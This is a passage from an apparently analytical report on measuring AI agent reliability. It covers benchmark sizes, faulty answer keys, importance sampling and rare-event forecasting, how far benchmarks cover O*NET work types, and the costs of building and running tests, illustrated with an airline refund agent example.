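### What 165 and 26 tasks can support

The study's 15 models and two benchmarks are enough to show broad patterns, such as that consistency improves slowly, but not that any one agent is ready to work alone. Even a perfect record on all 165 GAIA tasks would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.8%, compared with 11% for the 26 airline tasks.

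Scores for individual agents are also imprecise. If an agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, repeating the tasks doesn't reduce the margin of error. For such an agent with a score of 80%, the margin could be about 6 points on 165 tasks and 15 points on 26. Measures that depend on failures use even less data. An agent with 90% accuracy fails the equivalent of two or three of the 26 airline tasks, so those few tasks largely determine whether its confidence appears to distinguish failures from successes.

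Rare but serious mistakes are the hardest to find. Suppose an agent pays money to the wrong customer in 1% of conversations. If this happens at random, running the 26 tasks five times each has a 73% chance of revealing it at least once. If it happens every time on 1% of requests and never on the others, the chance is only 23%, because repeating a request gives the same result. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide such failures, but scoring safety separately doesn't help if the failure never occurs during testing.

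### Faulty tasks limit what a test can show

The airline test shrank from 50 tasks to 26 because the other 24 contained errors. A wrong answer key can make a correct agent fail a task no matter how many times the agent repeats it.

Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The dashboard's *Key Findings* page reports that predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so removing the faulty tasks makes its confidence look more accurate. Consistency didn't reliably improve. One likely reason is that an agent that fails a faulty task all five times gets a perfect consistency score for it.

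Agents can also pass faulty tasks. An agent that passed all 26 sound tasks and no others would score 52% on the full 50, but one agent on the dashboard scored 58.8%, so it must have passed some of the 24 faulty ones. Perhaps the faults were harmless, or the agent's answers contained the same mistakes as the answer key.

The same reasoning gives a partial check on ThinkingBox. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so at most 31 are impossible. That means at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed were possible. Their answer keys could still be wrong, since an agent can pass a task with a wrong key by making the same mistake as the key.

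Reviewers don't always agree on which tasks are faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four attempts to find the faults in the airline tasks, two by people and two by language models. The models read the records of failed runs and classified each failure as an agent error or a benchmark fault.

Errors like these affect other fields too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged that 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the checking program rejected the result, and in the other seven the task itself was broken.

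| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task required the battery level of a computer that had no battery data. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a check that the user was human from another. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business system, had no wrong verdicts in the sample, but the sample included only 24 WorkArena failures, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

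Reading the records takes judgement. Two language models first labelled all 150 failures and disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74. Two groups of people then reviewed every disagreement and a sample of the cases where the models agreed. The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, so it doesn't mean that 15% of the tasks are faulty.

Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve, because real failures become rarer while the false ones remain. A benchmark with a few wrong answers can still separate an agent that scores 50% from one that scores 70%, but not one that scores 99% from one that scores 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vendrow and colleagues, which examined benchmarks after removing such errors, for the finding that popular benchmarks track capability but don't measure reliability.

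Suppose an airline writes 300 refund tasks and 2% of them have wrong answer keys. An agent that never makes a mistake will be marked wrong on about six tasks and score 98%. An agent that really fails on 1% of refunds will be marked wrong on about nine, so about two-thirds of its recorded failures will be false. Neither could pass a test that allows no failures. For a flawless agent to have a 95% chance of passing such a test with 299 tasks, no more than about one task in 5,800 could have a wrong key.

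Few answer keys are that accurate when first written, but the airline can read every failed conversation and correct any wrong keys. Reading six or nine failures takes little work. The airline should decide beforehand what counts as a faulty task, and the reviewers shouldn't know which agent they are judging. Otherwise they may excuse real failures, which would make the test easier to pass than calculated.

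Reading only the failures misses mistakes that the checking program accepted. All but 30 of the ThinkingBox tasks check only the records, so an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer something false can still pass. Missed mistakes also mean the test needs more tasks. If the program misses 20% of an agent's mistakes at random, the airline needs 373 tasks without a recorded failure, instead of 299, to show that the true failure rate is below 1%. If the program misses half of them, the airline needs 598.

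## Whether targeted searches for failures can reduce the number of tests

An airline that suspects its agent mishandles certain requests can make them a larger share of its tests than they are of real traffic. Suppose 1% of refund requests involve vouchers, the agent fails on 10% of those, and it never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%. A test of 10,000 random refund requests would turn up about ten failures, and so would a test of 100 voucher requests.

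The airline then has to correct for its choice of requests. It found a 10% failure rate on 1% of the work, which gives an estimated overall failure rate of 0.1%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.030 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for the 10,000 random tests, so 100 well-chosen tests give about the same precision.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester draws N requests from a test mix Q instead of the real mix P, and weights each result by how common that request is in use:

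estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of f(x) × P(x)/Q(x).

Here f(x) is 1 if the agent fails on request x and 0 if it succeeds. If the test contains only voucher requests, each one is a hundred times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as a hundredth of a failure.

The estimate is right on average only if Q gives some chance to every request on which the agent can fail. Testing only voucher requests meets this condition only if the agent can't fail on any others. A safer design draws half the tests from voucher requests and half from the whole mix of requests. A voucher failure then has a weight of about 0.02, and any other failure has a weight of 2. In 200 tests, ten voucher failures would give an estimate of 0.1%, but one additional failure on an ordinary request would raise it to 1.1%.

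Importance sampling saves tests when the airline wants to measure failures it can already find, but not when it wants to rule out failures without assuming where they are. To show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%, the agent must handle about 30 voucher requests and 2,965 other requests without a failure. A random test would need the same total of 2,995 requests and would include about 30 voucher requests anyway. Testing more voucher requests doesn't reduce the number of other requests needed.

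Choosing difficult tasks without weighting the results gives a badly wrong estimate of an agent's success rate. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, had a language model rate the difficulty of benchmark tasks and checked how agents had done on the hardest fifth. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of those tasks exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. That helps a developer who wants failures to study. However, success rates estimated from the hardest fifth were typically off by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. Weighting can't correct this error, because the easier four-fifths of the tasks had no chance of being selected.

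### Learning where a model fails

The airline in the example already knew that vouchers were a weak spot. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could find such weak spots by itself. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, based on the GSM8K problem set, and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b (at low reasoning setting) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each question, they took a majority vote over several answers and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure.

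The program uses the cross-entropy method. It starts by drawing every name and number with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failed questions. After ten rounds, it mixes some of the original distribution back in so that every question can still be drawn. It then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling.

Targeted searches work because the failures cluster. In a template about juggling, one number is a fraction with 31 possible values. One of those values, 2/7, appeared in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this template. In one failure, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

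The table shows how many times as many questions uniform random testing would need to give an equally narrow range.

| Model | Template | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Length of a fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 times |
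| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |

Most of the reductions in the number of tests in the study were more than twofold, but the 156-fold reduction was far from typical. Voting removes a model's occasional mistakes and leaves its consistent ones, which are easier to target. An airline's agent normally handles a refund once, without a vote, so the smaller reductions are probably the better guide.

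Kim and colleagues checked their 99% ranges by repeating each estimate on 100 separate samples. They reported a reduction in tests only where 98 to 100 of the ranges contained the reference failure rate, which they had calculated from a billion draws of stored answers. The check shows that the method can produce reliable ranges. But a tester with a new agent has no reference rate, so they can't tell which settings would pass the same check.

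The method also needs failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because 100,000 questions had produced no failures. The lowest failure rate they measured was 0.017%, or about one in 5,900, which is well above the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" in the paper's title.

All these savings depend on the tester knowing how common each input is. A template defines these frequencies, but an airline would have to estimate them from logs. If voucher requests made up 2% of the work instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure rate in the example would be twice the estimate.

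### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A test with no failures can still include queries that sometimes fail, such as one that produces a bad output once in 500 runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of producing a bad output. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a test to estimate the highest in a much larger deployment.

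The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern among the riskiest queries. If p is the probability that the riskiest query in a set produces a bad output, ln(1/p) should shrink by the same proportion each time the set grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 refund requests goes wrong 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 goes wrong 1% of the time. Then ln(1/p) has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more falls of a third give a probability of about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

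In a test on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used the riskiest ten of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed so badly that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

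If a forecast of the failure rate is off by a factor of ten, an agent that is 99% reliable can appear to be 99.9% reliable. An airline could use such a forecast to learn that a serious mistake is likely somewhere in its next 100,000 refunds, but it would still need to test whether the agent meets a 99.9% standard.

The method reduces the number of distinct queries more than the number of runs. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by using the probability the model assigned to one specific harmful answer. An agent can get a refund wrong in many ways, so an airline would have to run each request repeatedly. At 100 runs each, 1,000 requests would take 100,000 runs. Jones and colleagues did sample outputs repeatedly in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half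 the time.

The forecast depends on the assumptions that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the tail keeps its shape beyond the range of the test. The second assumption is doubtful for an agent whose failures are all-or-nothing. For example, if an agent always misapplies one baggage rule and otherwise makes no mistakes, a test that never involves that rule contains no near misses to extrapolate from.

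### Splitting a long task into milestones

Estimating a rare success poses the same problem as estimating a rare failure. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues wanted to know how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure, at which they almost always failed. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* they divided each task into milestones, started the agent several times from each one, and combined the results. In its simplest form, the calculation for three milestones is

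P(task) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

An agent with a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones completes the whole task, on average, once in 10,000 runs. But 100 short runs started just before each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, so 400 short runs would be enough to roughly estimate the whole task's success rate.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one of the original results. Two Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of completing the task below one in 2,700. With full runs, it would take about 10,000 failures in a row to support that limit at the same 97.5% level. Each model's forty short runs were enough only because the calculation multiplied four small probabilities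 and assumed beforehand that every success rate at each milestone was equally likely.

Multiplying milestone success rates to estimate how often an agent completes a whole task assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked this on ten agent tasks that were easy enough to measure directly, using 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimated 97.5% range for one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the range for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low because agents had found other routes to the answer.

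Underestimating the probability of a failure is dangerous. An airline might assume that its agent pays the wrong customer only if it opens the wrong booking, misses the mismatch in names and then issues the refund, and so multiply the probabilities of these three steps. The resulting estimate will be too low if the agent can also open the right booking but pick the wrong card.

When an agent can try repeatedly, the estimate also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the record of forty failures to calculate how many attempts the agent could make with its chance of completing the task still below 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. It could make 169 if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. The limit is lower in the second case because the agent needs only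 one success at each of the four milestones, rather than four in a row.

Multiplying the success rates of two milestones can give far too low an estimate of how often the agent passes both if their successes share a cause. The same error can occur when multiplying the failure rates of backup versions of aircraft software. If two milestones each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the agent passes both 1% of the time. If both depend on the same lucky insight, the agent passes both 10% of the time.

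### Long, branching runs

Most evidence that targeted searches can greatly reduce the number of tests comes from short outputs, where a tester can reweight what the model writes. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from the models' internal activity, and that both beat random sampling, for small models and a precisely specified set of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for harmful answers to fixed queries, 1,000 targeted samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

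The largest reduction in tests comes from a method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). The method alters a copy of a model so that it produces a rare event more often, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to write it. For events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of a particular word, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling. The models were small, and the outputs were at most 50 tokens long. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

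Longer outputs make the weights unstable, because the weight for an output is the product of the weights for all its tokens. If the altered copy differs from the original by 1% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few runs can then determine the estimate. An airline that rents a model over the internet usually can't alter a copy of it anyway.

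Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling as an alternative to fixed milestones, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program regularly pauses unfinished outputs and gives more of the sampling budget to those that seem closer to the rare event. It doesn't need an altered copy of the model, but it estimates closeness from the model's internal signals, which a customer of a closed model can't see.

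*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so collecting 100 failures at random would take about 280,000 runs. Its method can target every step of a run, which again requires multiplying weights, or only the starting situation, which is simpler because it needs a single weight.

An airline can do the same by choosing risky requests and letting each conversation run normally. Each conversation then has one weight, however long it lasts, and the airline needs only its logs and a way to run the agent. This makes mistakes that depend on the request easier to find. Mistakes caused by a rare turn halfway through an ordinary refund will still appear only as often as they happen by chance.

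## How much work remains untested and what testing it would cost

An airline can search for an agent's weak spots only in work it has tests for, and nobody has written tests for most kinds of work. Measuring how much work is untested requires a list of the work people do, which researchers usually take from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, about 20 per occupation.

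An O*NET "task" is a type of task rather than a single test item. For example, one task listed for accountants is preparing adjusting journal entries, and a tester could write hundreds of different test items from it.

Estimates of how many entries an agent could take on depend on the filter used. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* keeps 2,131 that people do on a computer, while Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, count 5,806 that involve a computer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, find 11,768 for which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%.

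### Where existing benchmarks cluster

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, matched the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks to O*NET. They included benchmarks in which agents act step by step in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks correspond to real work. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and picked every matching entry from two lists, one of occupations and one of 41 general work activities, such as getting information. In a check of 90 examples, agreement between GPT-5 and two human annotators was about 90%.

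The total of 72,342 tasks overstates their variety, because three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) supply 68% of them. To save money, Wang and colleagues drew tasks from the large benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. They analysed 300 of the 12,251 tasks in WebShop, where agents shop online, and these covered only two of O*NET's 23 job families. They needed 10,288 tasks for all 43 benchmarks.

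Computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers, accounts for by far the largest share of benchmark tasks, mostly in programming. Benchmarks include almost no tasks from other fields that also do most of their work digitally.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
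| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Benchmark designers favour work they can describe in a short instruction and check with a program, whereas a manager's goals are often ambiguous and the results can take a long time to judge. Dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, also gets very little testing.

The benchmarks cover 13 of O*NET's 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of its 41 work activities (85.4%), so a family seems to count as covered even if the benchmarks include only a few of its tasks. The higher figure for activities is reassuring only if an agent that gathers information well in one job also does so in others. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* relies on a similar assumption, testing a handful of shared skills because studying thousands of tasks would be "prohibitively costly". But the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rankings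 suggest that skill in one job can be a poor guide to skill in another.

The survey also misses private tests. It could use only nine of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index and 220 of the 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval. Newer benchmarks have started to fill some of the gaps. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests healthcare and finance work, such as appeal letters and credit memos. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page also lists a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas.

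### Broad benchmarks have few tasks per type

Three benchmarks aim to cover a large part of the economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built the best known, *GDPval*, from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks that take a person about seven hours. Other professionals compare a model's output with a human's, without knowing which is which. In the original results, they rated the best model's work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

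An output can lose to an expert's on GDPval and still be usable, so a GDPval score isn't a success rate. When professionals reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of these losing outputs bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. Artificial Analysis compares models with each other on the public GDPval tasks, so its scores are even further from a success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 led its ranking in late November 2026, but a top-ranked model can still produce a lot of unusable work.

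The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Human evaluators decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%). Newer versions of that model have since come out.

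*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, and programs do most of the checking. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks, the highest rate in the paper. Of the 55 fields, GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Sixteen earlier benchmarks combined still miss 13. The benchmark's designers also drew up the list of fields, so its full coverage is unsurprising, but the comparison does show how narrow the other benchmarks are.

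Benchmarks this broad have few tasks for each type of work, and benchmarks of long tasks have even fewer. *AgencyBench* (2026) has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks in 21 categories. The last column below gives the result of the zero-failure formula for an agent that gets a perfect score on every task of one type.

| Benchmark | Types of work | Tasks | Average per type | Upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score |
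|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 1,320 | 30 | 10% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 fields | 1,490 | 27 | 11% |
| Remote Labor Index | 23 fields | 240 | 10 | 26% |
| Harvey's legal benchmark | 24 practice areas | 120 | 5 | 45% |
| AgencyBench | 32 scenarios | 138 | 4 | 53% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 21 categories | 46 | 2 | 78% |

None of these benchmarks could show 99% reliability for even one of its types. The types are also much broader than refunds. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, which is one or two for each of the occupation's 20 or so O*NET tasks. Anyone outside OpenAI has only the public set, with five tasks per occupation. *DAYJOB* reports that expert graders rated only 89% of those public tasks well specified. In Agents' Last Exam, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still awaiting a final check when the paper came out.

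Mertens and colleagues at MIT covered far more types of work than any of these benchmarks. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of O*NET tasks, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

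The results cover 6,648 O*NET tasks, more than a third of the list. Workers rated 60% of the answers usable as they stood, and 27% of them better than an average worker's. The usable share ranged only from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study leaves out purely physical tasks. For work that takes a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

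This is good evidence that models can do some of almost every kind of text-based work, but weak evidence of their reliability in any particular kind. No O*NET task had more than two examples, and only five of the 41 models answered each example. A given model therefore answered about one example in eight and never attempted most of the 6,648 tasks. The models also worked from a complete written description, with no files to open, software to operate or customers to question. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly consider the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession, though they expect higher-scoring models to be more useful.

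### What a run costs

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or $1.84 per run. Those runs used 2025 models on mostly short tasks. Short tasks can cost as little with a much newer model. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 website-programming tasks, at $1.19 per run.

Longer tasks cost more. Sun and colleagues put the average cost for a leading agent at $3 to $10 per run, with run times from tens of minutes to hours. The choice of agent affects cost even more than the length of the task does. The figures below divide each agent's total cost by the number of tasks, counting a task twice if it appears in two difficulty levels.

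| Agent on Agents' Last Exam | Tasks fully passed | Approximate cost per run | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 20.4% | $0.54 | $160 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | $3.56 | $1,070 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | $15.01 | $4,500 |

The most expensive of these agents cost about 28 times as much per run as the cheapest but passed about the same number of tasks. Running the most expensive agent 300 times would still cost less than many professionals earn in a month.

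Tests cost little to run only when a program can check the results. In GDPval, a professional needs 109 minutes on average to assess an output for the first time, time that Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. At that rate, checking 300 outputs costs $25,800, many times the cost of producing them. The original experiment collected three outputs per model for each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would cost about $170,000 if every comparison took as long as the first.

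Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other (71%). That may be good enough to show which of two models people prefer over hundreds of comparisons. But testing for a 1% failure rate requires a much clearer standard of correctness than one that two experts apply differently 29% of the time.

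### What a task costs to build

Few benchmark designers publish what their benchmarks cost to build. The most detailed figures again come from GDPval. A task in its public set takes a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this probably understates the real cost, since they recruited unusually experienced people. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth more, about $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each.

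These prices cover doing the work once, which a tester needs for a reference answer or to compare the agent with human staff. Turning the work into a test costs extra. GDPval tasks went through an average of five human reviews each, with revisions in between. If a review takes as long as grading an output, five reviews add $430 and bring the total to $791 per task. A set of 300 tasks would cost about $237,000, compared with a few hundred to a few thousand dollars to run an agent on them once.

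Even that leaves out the engineering needed to build each task. For Agents' Last Exam, an expert submits a past project with its files, the expected result and a way to score it. Reviewers accept it or send it back for revision. Engineers then set up a virtual computer with the right software, write the checking program and try the task themselves, and a committee of experts checks the result again. The rules exclude work that a program can't score. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task, but accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the two versions. Such rules make the results more trustworthy, but they also help explain why benchmarks contain so little management and legal work.

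Designers also pay for material they later discard. Mertens and colleagues threw out and replaced 43% of the ratings they first collected, because some participants failed attention checks, rushed, or gave contradictory answers. At that rate, a designer would have to collect about 175 ratings to get 100 usable ones.

Short tasks should be much cheaper because they take less time to write and check. GDPval's figures imply a wage of about $54 an hour. At that wage, if an airline employee could write and check a refund task in an hour, 300 such tasks would cost about $16,000. This is a guess, since none of the airline benchmarks has published its costs.

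### Keeping a benchmark usable

A company needs to test each new model before it takes over the work, so it can't buy a benchmark once and rely on it for years. Artificial Analysis lists five Anthropic models released between July and November 2026. Rerunning 300 refund tasks at $1.84 each costs $552, so running the test is easier than the rest of the testing work.

The software around the test also breaks. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for their nine benchmarks. Afterwards it took hours, but the connections to the models still needed repairs. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several scaffolds stopped working. Kapoor and colleagues also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that a scaffold for the airline tasks contained leaked benchmark data, and they had to drop the results.

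A model can change without warning. Kapoor and colleagues found that certain providers replace a model with a different version under the same name. Services that pass requests to several providers may also use compressed copies of a model, which can behave differently. An airline that rents its model would therefore have to repeat the test periodically, even if it had changed nothing itself.

The tasks need maintenance too. According to Artificial Analysis, version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed instructions and computer set-ups in version 2.0. Version 4.1 kept the 66 tasks of version 4.0 but updated the programs that check them. Scores from before and after such a repair aren't directly comparable, so a tester comparing a new agent with an old one has to run both on the repaired version.

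Tasks also lose their value when developers have seen them, because a model may have learned the answers. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private and plan to periodically move some into the public set and retire old public ones. A company faces the same problem on a smaller scale whenever it uses a failed test to repair its agent. Replacing a tenth of a 300-task set each year at $791 per task would cost about $24,000, more than rerunning the whole set 40 times at $1.84 per task.

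### Letting a model write the tests

Expert time is the main expense, so one way to save money is to have a language model write the tasks. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) tested this on three groups of occupations: business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. For each O*NET task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first listed the materials and tools a practical exam would need. For suitable tasks, it then wrote, in six steps, an overview, instructions, test materials such as a made-up dataset, rules for submitting answers, an answer key, and a program to score the answers.

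Only 149 of the 2,058 core tasks in these occupations were suitable, about 7% overall and roughly 3% to 10% in each group. The experiment allowed only automatically scored exams that a model could take by reading and writing text, without images, web searches or other software. A similar method might cover a larger share of the work of an agent that can use spreadsheets and browsers, but someone would also have to build test environments with those tools.

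Experts are still needed when a model writes the exams, because the quality checks can miss its mistakes. The model checked that each exam made sense and didn't refer to missing images or invented websites. If the program scored the answer key below 99%, the model tried again, up to three times. A passing score confirms that the key and the program agree, but the same model wrote both, so if it misunderstood a tax rule, the mistake would probably appear in each. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say that considerable work remains on validation.

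Producing examples was much easier in the MIT study. GPT-5 wrote enough acceptable ones for 11,536 of the 11,768 O*NET tasks that had passed the earlier screening, or 98%. Participants could reject an example as unrealistic, but they never rejected all six that GPT-5 had written for an O*NET task. The two studies screened tasks differently, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison of the models. But the MIT study could include open-ended work because people judged the answers, while the automatic exams needed answers that a program could score. Establishing the right answer seems to take more work than writing a plausible situation.

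Generated tasks may also be too simple. Wang and colleagues found that many automatically produced benchmarks contain only simplified fragments of real work, while tasks written by people tend to combine more skills. For example, a model might write 300 clear refund requests for an airline whose real customers leave out half the details and ask about two bookings at once.

A cheaper compromise is to have experts write a few situations and let a program vary the names, dates and amounts. Agents' Last Exam does this in places. One of its machining tasks has 18 versions with different workpieces, all scored by the same program. How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between results on versions of the same situation. The table shows what it would take to match the evidence from 299 independent tasks, at $361 per situation and $1.84 per run, assuming the extra versions cost nothing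 to write.

| Design | Situations | Versions of each | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task independent | 299 | 1 | 299 | $108,000 |
| Versions with ρ = 0.1 | 41 | 25 | 1,025 | $17,000 |
| Versions with ρ = 0.9 | 271 | 25 | 6,775 | $110,000 |

Templates cut the cost by about 85% when an agent's results vary a lot between versions of a task. When the agent nearly always succeeds on all versions or fails on all of them, as in the industrial maintenance benchmark, templates cost slightly more than writing every task separately.

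### The bill for a thousand types of work

The published prices give a rough estimate of what a large testing programme would cost. Suppose a group of companies wants 300 tasks for each of 1,000 task types, enough for a zero-failure test of 99% reliability on each type. They would need 300,000 tasks, four times as many as in the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues surveyed and 200 times as many as in Agents' Last Exam.

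| Item | Price per task | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work once for a reference answer | $361 | $108 million |
| Five expert reviews | $430 | $129 million |
| One run of an agent on short tasks | $1.84 | $0.6 million |
| One run of an agent on long tasks | $3 to $10 | $0.9 million to $3 million |
| Expert check of each output, if no program can do it | $86 | $26 million |

Building the tests would cost about $237 million and take around 2,400 people one year. Testing one agent would add $3 million or less if programs did all the checking, and up to $29 million if experts did. Testing each later model would cost only the added amount, plus repairs and replacement tasks.

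The building cost could be several times lower or higher. GDPval tasks take nearly seven hours, but if the average task took one hour to write and check, the total would fall to about $16 million. Raising the standard to 99.9% would increase the original estimate to about $2.4 billion. The estimate also assumes that every type needs 300 independent tasks and that results from one type provide no evidence about another.

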